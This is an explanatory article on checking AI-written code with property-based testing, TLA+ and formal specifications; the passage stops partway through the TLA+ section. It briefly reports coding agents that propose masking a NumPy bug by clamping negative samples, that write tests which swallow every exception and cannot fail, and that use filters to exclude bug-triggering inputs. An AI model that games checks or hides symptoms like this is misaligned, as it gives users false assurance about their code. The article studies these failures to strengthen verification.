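# Formal verification and executable specifications for AI-written code: TLA+, Dafny and property-based testing

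## Why specifications matter when a model writes the code

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to show that a program, or the design behind it, meets a specification. A specification states precisely what the program must do but leaves open how. An executable specification is one that a machine can run or explore, so a tool can automatically compare code with it. Both ideas long predate language models. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the logic of programs to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969.

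Three techniques cover much of the range between ordinary testing and full proof. Property-based testing runs code on many generated inputs and checks a general rule on each. TLA+ is a language for describing system designs, and its model checker explores every state that a small model of the design can reach. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code meets its specification for all permitted inputs. Engineers used all three before language models wrote code. Now people hand whole tasks to coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and report back when the work seems finished. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) argues that line-by-line review cannot keep pace with the output of such agents, and that people will have to inspect evidence about the code instead of the code itself.

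### Evidence for each program

A language model writes code one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling routine picks one, so the same request can yield quite different programs. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a comparison of C++ code by models and by people, draws three independent solutions per model and task because a vulnerability in one sample may be absent from the next. On some models, developers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls the randomness, to zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that hardware effects such as concurrency on graphics processors can still change the output.

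Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how this variation affects longer work. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of real Python projects, and ran every chain eight times with each agent. A single attempt left the project passing every hidden test 51% of the time on average, while at least one of the eight attempts did so for 71% of the chains. So on many chains, the same agent with the same instructions succeeded on one run and failed on another.

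A model's average success rate can still be steady. In *Validating Formal Specifications*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements in three separate runs, and its success rate was close to 96% each time. Such an average helps developers choose a model, but it doesn't show whether a particular output is correct. The model's own confidence doesn't seem to show this either. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports average token probabilities typically above 0.90 for both correct and incorrect programs. For two of the models, CodeLlama and QwenCoder, the incorrect programs had higher probabilities than the correct ones.

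So the assurance has to attach to each program, and a good record on the part of the producer won't do. The early statement of this idea dates from 1997, when Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, considered a computer that receives a program from a source it has no reason to trust. A cryptographic signature would establish who wrote the program, but trusted people make mistakes too. Necula's mechanism works like this:

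1. The consumer of the code publishes a safety policy: which operations the foreign code may perform, and what must hold when it starts and when it returns.
2. The producer writes the code together with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and ships both.
3. The consumer computes from the code and the policy a logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the code complies.
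4. A short validation program checks that the attached proof really proves that formula. Only then does the consumer run the code.

The consumer has to trust only the validator and the policy. Tampering with the code or the proof will usually cause a rejection, and if an altered pair still passes, the altered code is also safe. The producer does the hard work of finding a proof once, and the consumer does the quick work of checking it. Compiler engineers use a similar method called translation validation, which *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes as checking each output of an untrusted generator rather than the generator itself. Very little changes when the producer is a language model. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) concludes that the user needs to trust the specification and the proof checker, but not the model.

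That still leaves the question of what the evidence is evidence *of*.

### A small request with two holes in it

Suppose a developer gives an agent this task: "Apply a list of withdrawals to an account. The account must not be overdrawn." The balance is 100 and the withdrawals are 70, 50 and 20. The first withdrawal leaves 30, which is too little to cover the second. The request doesn't specify what should happen next, and at least four different programs would satisfy it.

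| What the program does | Amounts it pays out | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the whole list, because the total exceeds the balance | none | 100 |
| Stops at the first withdrawal that doesn't fit | 70 | 30 |
| Skips the withdrawal that doesn't fit and goes on | 70, 20 | 10 |
| Pays out whatever is left | 70, 30 | 0 |

The other hole concerns retries. A customer's phone sends a withdrawal of 20, the program charges the account, and the network loses the reply, so the phone sends the request again. A program that treats the second request as new charges the customer twice, but one that drops any withdrawal resembling an earlier one blocks customers who do want to take out 20 twice. The program can't distinguish these cases by the amount alone. Sion and April give nearly the same example: a payment times out, the client retries, and the service stores two transactions.

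Suppose the bank wants the third program in the table and wants it never to charge twice for a retried request. How would the developer find out whether the agent has written that program?

### Why example tests are a weak target

Developers usually check code with a set of tests. An example test pairs one chosen input with an oracle, a judgement of what the right output is. The input may not expose a bug, and the oracle may be wrong.

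The first problem is that tests cover only some inputs. A natural test for the account starts at 100, withdraws 30 and 20, and checks that 50 remains. All four programs in the table pass it, with or without protection against retries. More examples would help, but no finite suite can cover the infinitely many possible lists of withdrawals. Timing is also an input, though few tests control it. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) describes a case with two callers and one item in stock. Both callers check the stock and see 1, then both subtract 1, leaving the stock at −1. The same code works correctly with a single caller. The problem is worse when an agent revises its code until the tests pass. Sion and April point out that any passing program ends the loop, and that far more programs pass than are correct.

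The oracle can be wrong even after careful review. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each vetted by three experts before its release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found material faults in the tests or the problem description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. One of these imported a function by the name `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. The sample was not random. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, so faulty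 tests were likely to be overrepresented. Even so, the audit found faults in about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the intended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, were also broken. Some of those had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed.

People wrote those tests, but when one model writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding. An agent that takes the request to mean "stop at the first withdrawal that doesn't fit" will return 30 for the list above and naturally write a test that expects 30.

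Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes, using five mostly small models. They had each model write solutions to standard programming tasks, kept solutions that gave wrong outputs, and discarded those whose faults were easy to expose. Then they asked the model for tests, either in the same conversation right after the faulty code or in a fresh conversation with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests from the fresh conversation detected 25% of the faults, while tests that followed the faulty code detected 14%. Both kinds ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average, so line coverage, the usual measure of thoroughness, did not reveal how many faults the tests missed. *Evaluating and Mitigating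 the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting that only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one.

Separating the tester from the builder helps, but 25% is still little protection, and independent tests bring errors of their own. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, four models wrote test suites from the description alone, and only 30% to 56% of each model's suites accepted the correct human solution. Asking models to review finished code was barely better than guessing, with ten reviewers reaching the right verdict 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

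### Saying what the program must do

A specification states the rule that code must follow, instead of listing examples. For code that starts, runs and stops, its two main parts are a precondition, which must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition, which the code then guarantees. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* set out axioms and rules of inference for proving that a program meets such a specification. In his notation, P {Q} R means that if P holds before the program Q starts, then R holds when Q finishes.

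To close the hole about retries, the bank gives each withdrawal request an identifier, which a retry repeats, and the account keeps a record of the identifiers it has charged. The specification then reads:

- Precondition: the starting balance is zero or more, every amount is greater than zero, and requests with the same identifier carry the same amount.
- Postcondition: taking the requests in order, the program charges a request exactly when its identifier is not yet in the record and its amount is no larger than the balance at that moment. It adds each charged identifier to the record. The final balance is the starting balance minus the charged amounts.

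The written rule removes both ambiguities. Starting from 100 with an empty record, the list 70, 50, 20 with three different identifiers must end at 10, and a request for 20 that arrives twice must end at 80. Writing the rule out also reveals a question about retries that the original request left open. A skipped request never enters the record, so the program treats a retry as a new request. Here that makes no difference, since withdrawals only lower the balance and it still won't cover the amount. If the bank later adds deposits, a retry might succeed an hour after the first attempt, and somebody has to decide whether it should.

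An invariant is a statement that stays true at every step of a loop or in every reachable state of a system. For the account, one invariant is that the balance is never below zero. Another is that the balance plus everything charged during the run equals the starting balance. Invariants let a proof cover a list of any length, because a statement that is true at the start and preserved by each step stays true however many steps there are.

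A counterexample is a concrete input or sequence of steps that breaks the specification. The request for 20 that arrives twice is a counterexample to any program that ends at 60. Counterexamples are also useful to an agent. Cuadron and Gupta found with two models that naming the failing tests once led to as much repair as about three rounds of repeating that the work was wrong.

Rules about systems that keep running come in two kinds. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, for example that the balance never drops below zero and no identifier is charged twice. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request is eventually answered with a charge or a refusal. A test can catch a safety violation at the moment it happens, but it can't confirm a liveness violation however long the tester waits, because the answer might still come.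 Hoare's notation requires R to hold only if Q finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies any postcondition, and termination has to be proved separately.

On this account, a program is correct only relative to a specification. The program that stops at the first oversized withdrawal breaks the rule above but would be correct under a different bank's rule. Necula proves that a hand-optimised routine for summing a list reads only memory it may read and returns an integer. He does not prove that the integer is the sum, because the policy did not require it. Useless code can also satisfy a rule. Eisele observes of his inventory that a method that refuses every reservation also keeps the stock from going negative. Sion and April separate two conditions. The program must satisfy the specification, and the specification, together with the assumptions about the environment, must deliver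 what people wanted. Checking a program against its specification establishes only the first condition.

### What a pass means

Even on that first condition, a pass means something different for each method. When a property-based test passes, the tool has found no counterexample in the runs it sampled, perhaps a thousand random lists of withdrawals, but the next list could still break the rule. When a TLA+ model passes, no reachable state of a bounded model breaks the rule. If the model has two clients, one retry per client and balances up to 3, for example, the checker has covered every order of events within those bounds, but it has not checked a third client or the production code. When Dafny accepts a program, no permitted input of any size breaks the postcondition, provided that the stated assumptions hold, including that callers respect the precondition and that the verifier and compiler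 are sound.

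## Property-based testing

Of the three methods, property-based testing is the closest to the tests that developers already write. The real code still runs and an assertion still checks the result, but a part of the test called the generator now chooses the inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the aim as a formula. For a program f with precondition pre and a property P:

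∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

In words, for every input x in the input space X that meets the precondition, the property holds for x and the program's output. X is usually too large to enumerate, so the test checks the formula on a sample.

### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Many other languages now have a similar library. Python's is Hypothesis, and most of the experiments below use it. A test runs like this:

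1. The generator draws an input. The library supplies generators for integers, text, lists and so on, and the developer combines them into a generator for whatever the program takes.
2. The test runs the program on that input.
3. An assertion checks the property. If it holds, the library returns to the first step. Hypothesis stops after 100 inputs unless the developer sets another number.
4. If the assertion fails, the library shrinks the input. It tries simpler versions, keeps any that still fail, and reports the simplest one it finds.

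Shrinking matters because most of a random failing input is irrelevant to the failure. A list of forty withdrawals may break a rule because of two of them, and it's hard to see which two. The shrinker deletes elements and lowers numbers, rerunning the test after each change. The smaller input must still satisfy the precondition, or the shrinker might report a withdrawal of 0, which callers are not allowed to send. Hypothesis shrinks the record of random choices behind the input and reruns the generator on the simplified record, so every candidate is an input the generator could have produced.

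### Four kinds of property

The hard part is usually finding a rule that is worth checking. Four patterns cover many cases.

| Kind of property | Textbook example | On the account |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Decoding an encoded value returns the original value | Saving the account and loading it again gives the same balance and record |
| Invariant | A sorted list is in order | The balance is never below zero |
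| Agreement with a simple reference program | A fast routine returns what a slow, obvious one returns | The final balance matches that of a short program copied from the postcondition |
| Relation between two runs | sin(π − x) = sin(x) | Sending the whole list of requests twice gives the same balance as sending it once |

A single property rarely specifies a program completely. Naziri and colleagues point out that a sorting routine that drops elements still passes a test that checks only the order. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quicksort that loses every element equal to its pivot (the element it uses to split the list). To catch this bug, the test must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times, and the generator must produce lists with duplicates.

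A reference program gives the strongest check because it specifies the entire correct output. For the account, the reference would be about as long as the real code, so it is worth writing only if the production version is more complicated, with a database, a cache or several servers. One test in Naziri and colleagues' study checks a function in the machine-learning library JAX that averages numbers over groups of devices. Its reference program simply computes each group's mean in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library. The engineers of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, compare their production code with a formal model in the same way.

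A relation between two runs is useful when nobody knows the right answer for a given input. The relation in the table catches a program that charges a retried request twice, without anyone calculating the correct balance, but it doesn't catch a program that refuses every request.

### Breaking the account program

Suppose an agent writes the following code. Retries can wait, so each withdrawal here is a new request.

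```python
def apply_withdrawals(balance, amounts):
    opening = balance
    for amount in amounts:
        if amount <= opening:
            balance -= amount
    return balance
```

The program mistakenly compares each withdrawal with the opening balance instead of the current one. Many sensible hand-written tests pass anyway. Starting from 100, withdrawals of 30 and 20 leave 50. Withdrawals of 150 and 20 leave 80, because the program correctly skips the first. A single withdrawal of 100 leaves 0, and the program refuses a withdrawal of 5 from an empty account. The code goes wrong only when earlier withdrawals have used up money that a later one needs. For example, starting from 100, withdrawals of 70, 50 and 20 leave −40.

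The property test needs just one rule:

```python
@given(st.integers(0, 1000), st.lists(st.integers(1, 1000)))
def test_never_overdrawn(balance, amounts):
    assert apply_withdrawals(balance, amounts) >= 0
```

The first line names the two generators, one for a balance from 0 to 1,000 and one for a list of amounts from 1 to 1,000. This bug is easy to hit. If the list has two withdrawals, and the test draws them evenly from the same range as the balance, about one input in six triggers it. Suppose the first failure is a balance of 412 with the withdrawals 97, 388, 15 and 240. One possible route for the shrinker is:

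| Change | Balance | Withdrawals | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 412 | [97, 388, 15, 240] | −328 | fails |
| Delete 97 | 412 | [388, 15, 240] | −231 | fails, keep |
| Delete 15 | 412 | [388, 240] | −216 | fails, keep |
| Delete 388 | 412 | [240] | 172 | passes, undo |
| Lower the balance | 388 | [388, 240] | −240 | fails, keep |
| Lower the first amount | 388 | [149, 240] | −1 | fails, keep |
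| Lower the balance | 240 | [149, 240] | −149 | fails, keep |
| Lower the first amount | 240 | [1, 240] | −1 | fails, keep |
| Lower both 240s together | 1 | [1, 1] | −1 | fails, keep |

The last step starts from a balance of 240 and withdrawals of [1, 240]. Lowering any single number makes the test pass, so a shrinker that changed only one number at a time would stop there. Hypothesis can continue because it also tries lowering two numbers together.

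A balance of 1 with withdrawals [1, 1] is the simplest input that can fail. With a balance of 0, the faulty program skips every withdrawal, and a single withdrawal that fits the opening balance can't overdraw the account. The report therefore contains only what is needed to trigger the bug, two withdrawals that each fit the opening balance but together exceed it.

### What a hundred passing runs are worth

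Suppose a bug shows up on a fraction p of the inputs that the generator draws. One run misses it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a bug occurs on 1 in 10,000 inputs, the chance that 100 runs all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 runs. At a millisecond each, they would take half a minute, but if each run needed a second to start a server, they would take more than eight hours. Even if a bug occurs on 3% of inputs, 100 runs will miss it about one time in twenty.

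But p depends on the generator as well as the bug. Suppose a program allows a withdrawal only if it is less than the balance, so it wrongly stops customers from emptying their accounts. The never-overdrawn rule can't catch this bug, because refusing a withdrawal never overdraws an account, so the test compares the program with a reference. If the balance is anywhere from 2 to 10,000 and the generator draws a single amount uniformly from 1 to 10,000, the amount equals the balance once in 10,000 draws on average, which is the hopeless case above.

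A different generator is much more likely to find the bug with the same program, property and number of runs. Half the time it draws an amount as before, and half the time it picks evenly among balance − 1, balance and balance + 1. The chance of hitting the bug rises to about 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 per run, and the probability that 100 runs all miss it falls to (5/6)¹⁰⁰, about one in 80 million.

The formula is only a guide for real tools. Hypothesis adapts its search and tries boundary values, such as zero and the ends of a range, more often than others. Its draws therefore aren't independent, and it finds some bugs sooner than uniform sampling would. But it doesn't favour a boundary specific to this program, such as an amount equal to the balance, unless the developer builds that into the generator.

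### Retries and sequences of calls

The effect is stronger for retries, where two requests share an identifier. If the generator draws identifiers from a range of a billion, the chance that a list of five requests contains a repeat is about one in a hundred million, so the test will almost never include a retry. If it draws them from a pool of three, every list of five contains at least one.

The precondition requires requests with the same identifier to carry the same amount. Naziri and colleagues call a constraint between one input and another relational, and note that it usually needs a custom generator because the built-in ones draw each value independently. Here the generator can first draw three identifiers with an amount for each, and then draw a list from those three requests. For a program that ignores identifiers, the smallest failing input is a balance of 2 and a request for 1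 that arrives twice. The program leaves a balance of 0 instead of 1.

Hypothesis has a function, `assume`, that discards any input that doesn't satisfy a condition. Using it to require that all identifiers differ would satisfy the precondition in one line, but would also discard every retry.

Some bugs appear only after several calls in a particular order. A stateful test generates the sequence of calls as well as their arguments. To test a bank account in Hypothesis, for example, the developer writes one rule for each operation, such as withdrawing, depositing or retrying, and usually keeps a simple model of the account to compare with the real one. The library picks rules at random, applies each operation to both the model and the real account, and checks after every step that they agree. If they don't, it shrinks the sequence by deleting calls and simplifying their arguments.

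For example, suppose the code wrongly adds skipped requests to its record of charged identifiers. This does no harm until the bank introduces deposits and decides that a retry may succeed after one. Three calls on an empty account then expose the fault: a request for 1, a deposit of 1, and a retry of the request. The balance should end at 0, but the faulty code refuses the retry and leaves it at 1. An ordinary stateful test runs its calls one after another, so it wouldn't find Eisele's bug, which occurs only when calls from two callers overlap with one item in stock.

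### An agent that looks for properties

Writing all this takes time, which is one reason example tests remain more popular. Language models could do the work instead. An early study, *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues, 2023), gave models the documentation of Python functions and asked for tests. About 42% of the tests from GPT-4, the best model tried, ran without error and passed on the library. The models wrote their tests in one or two steps and never ran them.

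*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs and revises its own tests. The agent is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It directs the model to read a module and the code that calls it, propose properties that the documentation or the callers support, and write Hypothesis tests for them. After running the tests, the model must check whether a short script can reproduce each failure, whether real callers ever send such an input, and whether the code claims the property. If the failure looks like a false alarm, the model revises the test and runs it again. Otherwise it writes a bug report.

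The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. Fifteen packages came from the standard library, fifteen were well-known ones such as NumPy and pandas, and seventy were chosen at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent produced 984 bug reports. Model use cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report.

Two authors then judged 50 of the reports. Of these, 56% described valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%), and 32% were both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The sample came from the 80% of reports that the model had scored highest, so the rate over all 984 is probably lower. Before discussing their disagreements, the two judges agreed only modestly (kappa 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so even experts can disagree about what counts as a bug. Ranking helped identify valid reports, since 18 of the 21 that received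 full marks on a later scoring scheme were valid.

The authors calculate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug from these figures. This estimate assumes that the 56% rate holds for every report, and it excludes the cost of having people sort the valid reports from the rest. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, they describe a later phase in which three paid experts reviewed the most serious reports. The reviews took an average of one hour per bug, and an hour of expert time costs far more than $10.

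Their best-known find was a bug in NumPy's `numpy.random.wald`, which draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. The agent knew from general mathematics that this distribution produces only positive values, so it wrote a test requiring that no sample be negative. The test's generator drew means between 10⁸ and 10¹⁵, with 1,000 samples for each input, and the test failed at a mean of 10⁸. The cause was catastrophic cancellation, in which a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers and is left with mostly rounding error. The agent suggested replacing negative samples with zero, which would have hidden the symptom. The researchers instead rewrote the calculation and measured a drop in relative error of nearly ten orders of magnitude. The NumPy maintainers merged the change.

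The agent also found simpler bugs, such as a function in an Amazon toolkit that should split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent tested the round-trip property that joining the chunks must give back the original dictionary. The shrunk counterexample was a two-entry dictionary with a chunk size of one.

Python libraries are convenient targets because tests can call them directly. Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent, with newer models, on ten programs in five fields, including the database PostgreSQL, the compiler GCC and the remote-login software OpenSSH. Most of these programs take text in their own language, so the generator has to write valid queries or programs. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that others had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136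 and rejected 3, and the rest await an answer. Since the researchers chose which reports to file, the 3 rejections don't measure how often the agent raises a false alarm.

The study also compared the agent with fuzzers, which run a program on generated inputs and mostly watch for crashes. On the compilers, one fuzzer found 23 crashes and another found 4. The agent also found 4, but neither fuzzer found any of the same ones. Across the whole study, most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it includes a rule that correct results must satisfy.

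### Finding planted bugs

In studies of real software, researchers can count an agent's valid bug reports but can't tell how many bugs it missed. To measure the misses in PBT-Bench, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and grouped them into 100 problems. Each bug violates a rule in the library's documentation, goes undetected by the library's own tests, and rarely shows up on generic random inputs. The agent gets the buggy library, its documentation and its existing tests. The agent is credited with finding a bug if a test it writes fails on the buggy library and passes when that bug alone is fixed.

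The researchers assigned each bug a level. A level 1 bug requires the input to meet at most one special condition, such as a value range. A level 2 bug requires several conditions at once. A level 3 bug shows up only in a sequence of calls or a comparison of several runs.

Each model was tested with two prompts. The open-ended prompt asked for a test that fails because of a bug. It didn't mention property-based testing, and no agent given this prompt used Hypothesis. The other prompt required Hypothesis, listed kinds of properties to look for, and asked for tests of everything in the documentation. The table gives the percentage of planted bugs found.

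| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 83 | 93 | 83 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 81 | 88 | 83 | 76 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 54 | 78 | 87 | 79 | 68 |
| GLM 5.1 | 67 | 72 | 76 | 75 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 63 | 71 | 68 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64 | 61 | 71 | 62 | 50 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 38 | 58 | 66 | 59 | 52 |
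| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31 | 54 | 69 | 56 | 42 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50 | 42 | 53 | 44 | 30 |

The figures by level are for the property prompt. Every model did worst on level 3, which fits the account example, where the deposit bug takes three calls in the right order to trigger.

The Opus 4.8 results suggest that the gap between the two prompts doesn't measure the benefit of property-based testing. Under the open-ended prompt, that model found at least one bug in 97% of the problems and then stopped, with a median of two tests per problem. Jing and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt that required Hypothesis and full coverage of the documentation but left out the list of property kinds. Opus 4.8 did just as well with it as with the full property prompt. The researchers think the request for full coverage accounts for most of the improvement, though the experiment can't separate its effect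 from that of using Hypothesis. The list did help some weaker models, adding about 7 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 11 for DeepSeek V3.2. Grok 4.1 Fast did worse with the full property prompt.

The two styles of test also find different bugs. With the property prompt, Sonnet 4.6 found 87% of the bugs in at least two of its three runs. Adding the tests the same model wrote under the open-ended prompt raised this to 95%. A developer who can do a second run might find more bugs by asking for the other kind of test than by asking for the same kind again.

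These percentages don't carry over to ordinary software, because the researchers chose bugs that a property test could in principle catch. They also dropped or redesigned any problem in which two reference models, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, both found every bug on the first try. The benchmark is useful for comparing agents and seeing how their tests fail.

### Properties while the code is being written

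Developers can also use properties earlier, to steer a model towards correct code. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, splits the work between two models. The first writes the program, while the second reads the task, proposes five properties, turns them into assertions and writes 64 test inputs. The system discards any property that contradicts the examples in the task, runs the program on all the inputs, and picks the failing input with the fewest tokens. The first model then receives that input, the wrong output and the broken property, and tries again, up to five times. Strictly speaking, this is a relative of property-based testing, since a model writes the inputs instead of a random generator.

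One of their experiments isolates the effect of the property. They took programs that had failed an example test and gave the model one chance to repair them, describing the same failure in one of two ways. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks, 28.1% of programs were correct before repair. This rose to 32.0% when the model was given the input, the expected output and the actual output, and to 36.2% when the failure was described as the violation of a general rule.

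On the easy LiveCodeBench problems, feedback with the shortest failing input raised the success rate by 13.2 points, compared with 9.1 points for the longest. The small failing inputs that a shrinker produces are therefore probably useful to models as well as to people.

The full method raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on all of LiveCodeBench from 63.1% to 75.5%. The best rival repair method reached 72.8%, so most of the gain comes from having some repair loop, and properties add a few points. Each round uses about 1.6 times as many tokens as a round of one simple repair method, but two rounds scored higher than five rounds of that method.

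Property tests can also find bugs in programs that pass their unit tests (example tests of single functions). In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues ran model-written property tests on programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had passed the unit tests in two standard benchmarks. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of these programs failed a property test. On one benchmark, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a hidden test suite still failed. Some of these failures may not be bugs, because the property itself can be wrong.

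At least one commercial tool, Kiro from Amazon Web Services, builds on this idea. Its agent writes a specification before any code, and the user corrects the specification until it covers what they want. According to Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?*, the tool then translates the written requirements into an executable specification and checks the generated code against it with property-based tests. For the account, a requirement such as "a retried request must not be charged again" might become a property over all accounts and all requests: if the record already contains a request's identifier, sending the request again leaves the balance unchanged. This is the vendor's own description, and it presents the advantage over other kinds of testing as a belief. Because a model translates the requirements, a correct requirement can still become a wrong property.

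### When agents write poor properties

That risk applies to every system above. If models write faulty code and faulty example tests, why trust their properties?

Some of the properties are false and reject correct code. The python-dateutil library has a function that returns the date of Easter, and the agent of Maaz and colleagues decided that the result must be a Sunday. It reported a bug because one of the function's methods returned a Friday for the year 2480. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, because the methods follow different calendar systems. The developers of Hypothesis, in *A Claude Code command for Hypothesis*, call such misunderstandings by far the most fundamental way in which models fail at this task. In the review of 50 reports, 44% were not valid bugs even after the agent had checked its own failures, which gives a rough measure of the problem.

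A weak property is harder to notice than a false one, because its test passes and nobody looks at it again. In one study, He and colleagues inserted model-written properties into programs whose results were known. Before any repair, 25.3% of the results were wrong answers that raised no error. The properties turned about half of these into explicit failures, leaving 12.6% of results silently wrong. In the worst case, a test can't fail at all. The Easter test in Maaz and colleagues' appendix wraps its assertions in a handler that ignores every exception. A failed assertion in Python is an exception, so the test as printed passes whatever the function returns. In another run, the agent noticed the same mistake in a passing test and removed the handler, after which the test failed and exposed a real bug.

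Even a correct and strong property finds nothing if the generator never produces the inputs that trigger the bug. Jing and colleagues classified 160 cases in which an agent with the property prompt had missed a bug. In 31% of them, the agent had used `assume` to discard the inputs that trigger it. One test for a bug in the handling of duplicate values began by assuming that the two values differed. In another 31%, the generator drew from the wrong range. Wrong assertions caused only 21% of the misses, compared with 59% under the open-ended prompt. The Hypothesis developers see a milder form of this problem, in which models limit the length of a list for no reason. Telling the model not to do this helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

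Some evidence suggests that properties are still easier for models to get right than solutions. In a test by He and colleagues on 100 LiveCodeBench problems, a DeepSeek model produced a correct solution for 63% and verified solutions correctly for 87%. On the hard problems, the figures were 32% and 77%. Discarding checks that contradicted the task's examples raised the overall verification figure to 93%, but this filter requires correct examples, which ordinary requests often don't include.

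Developers can also check a property test by putting a known fault into the code, such as the comparison with the opening balance, and seeing whether the test fails. If it passes, either the property is too weak or the generator never produces an input that triggers the fault. This check won't catch a misreading of the requirements that the code and the property share. For example, if the program and its reference both wrongly stop at the first oversized withdrawal, they will agree on every random list. To catch such a mistake, someone who knows what the bank wants has to read the property.

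## How TLA+ checks a design

TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, works through every order of events that a short mathematical description of the design allows, without running the code. A test that runs two callers at the same time could expose faults that an ordinary stateful test misses, but it would cover only the timings that happened to come up.

Leslie Lamport designed TLA+ more than 30 years ago. He also devised Paxos, an algorithm that lets several machines agree on a value. TLA stands for Temporal Logic of Actions, and Lamport's *Specifying Systems* (2002) is the reference book for the language.

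### States and steps

TLA+ describes a system by its variables. A state gives each variable a value, and a behaviour is an infinite sequence of states. A specification is a formula that is true of the behaviours the design allows and false of all others.

Take the retried withdrawal. The first request is still in progress when the retry arrives, so two workers (server processes) each hold a copy of the same request. Each worker first reads whether the account's record already contains the request. If it doesn't, the worker debits the account and adds the request to the record. The bank's rule is that each request debits the account at most once. Without the lines that open and close the file, the specification is:

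```
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANT Workers
VARIABLES at, done, debits
vars == <<at, done, debits>>

Init == /\ at = [w \in Workers |-> "read"]
        /\ done = FALSE
        /\ debits = 0

Read(w) == /\ at[w] = "read"
           /\ at' = [at EXCEPT ![w] = IF done THEN "end" ELSE "debit"]
           /\ UNCHANGED <<done, debits>>

Debit(w) == /\ at[w] = "debit"
            /\ at' = [at EXCEPT ![w] = "end"]
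            /\ done' = TRUE
            /\ debits' = debits + 1

Next == \E w \in Workers : Read(w) \/ Debit(w)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

AtMostOnce == debits <= 1
```

The engineer chooses the value of the constant `Workers` when running TLC. The variable `at` holds each worker's position in its program, `done` is true once the record contains the request, and `debits` counts the charges. The specification leaves out the balance and the amount because the rule doesn't depend on them. The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\E` means "there exists". So `Init` requires that every worker is about to read, the record doesn't contain the request, and nobody has debited the account.

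`Read(w)` and `Debit(w)` are actions. An action is a statement about a step, which is a pair of consecutive states, and a prime marks a variable's value in the later state. So `debits' = debits + 1` is true of a step if the new count is one more than the old count; it isn't an assignment. An action has to list the variables it leaves unchanged, because if `Read` didn't mention `done`, `done` could have any value after the step. `Next` is true of a step if some worker reads or debits.

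In mathematical notation, the whole design is the formula

Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

The box, typed as `[]`, means "always". The expression `[Next]_vars` is short for "`Next`, or `vars′ = vars`". So the first state satisfies `Init`, and every step after it either follows `Next` or changes none of the variables.

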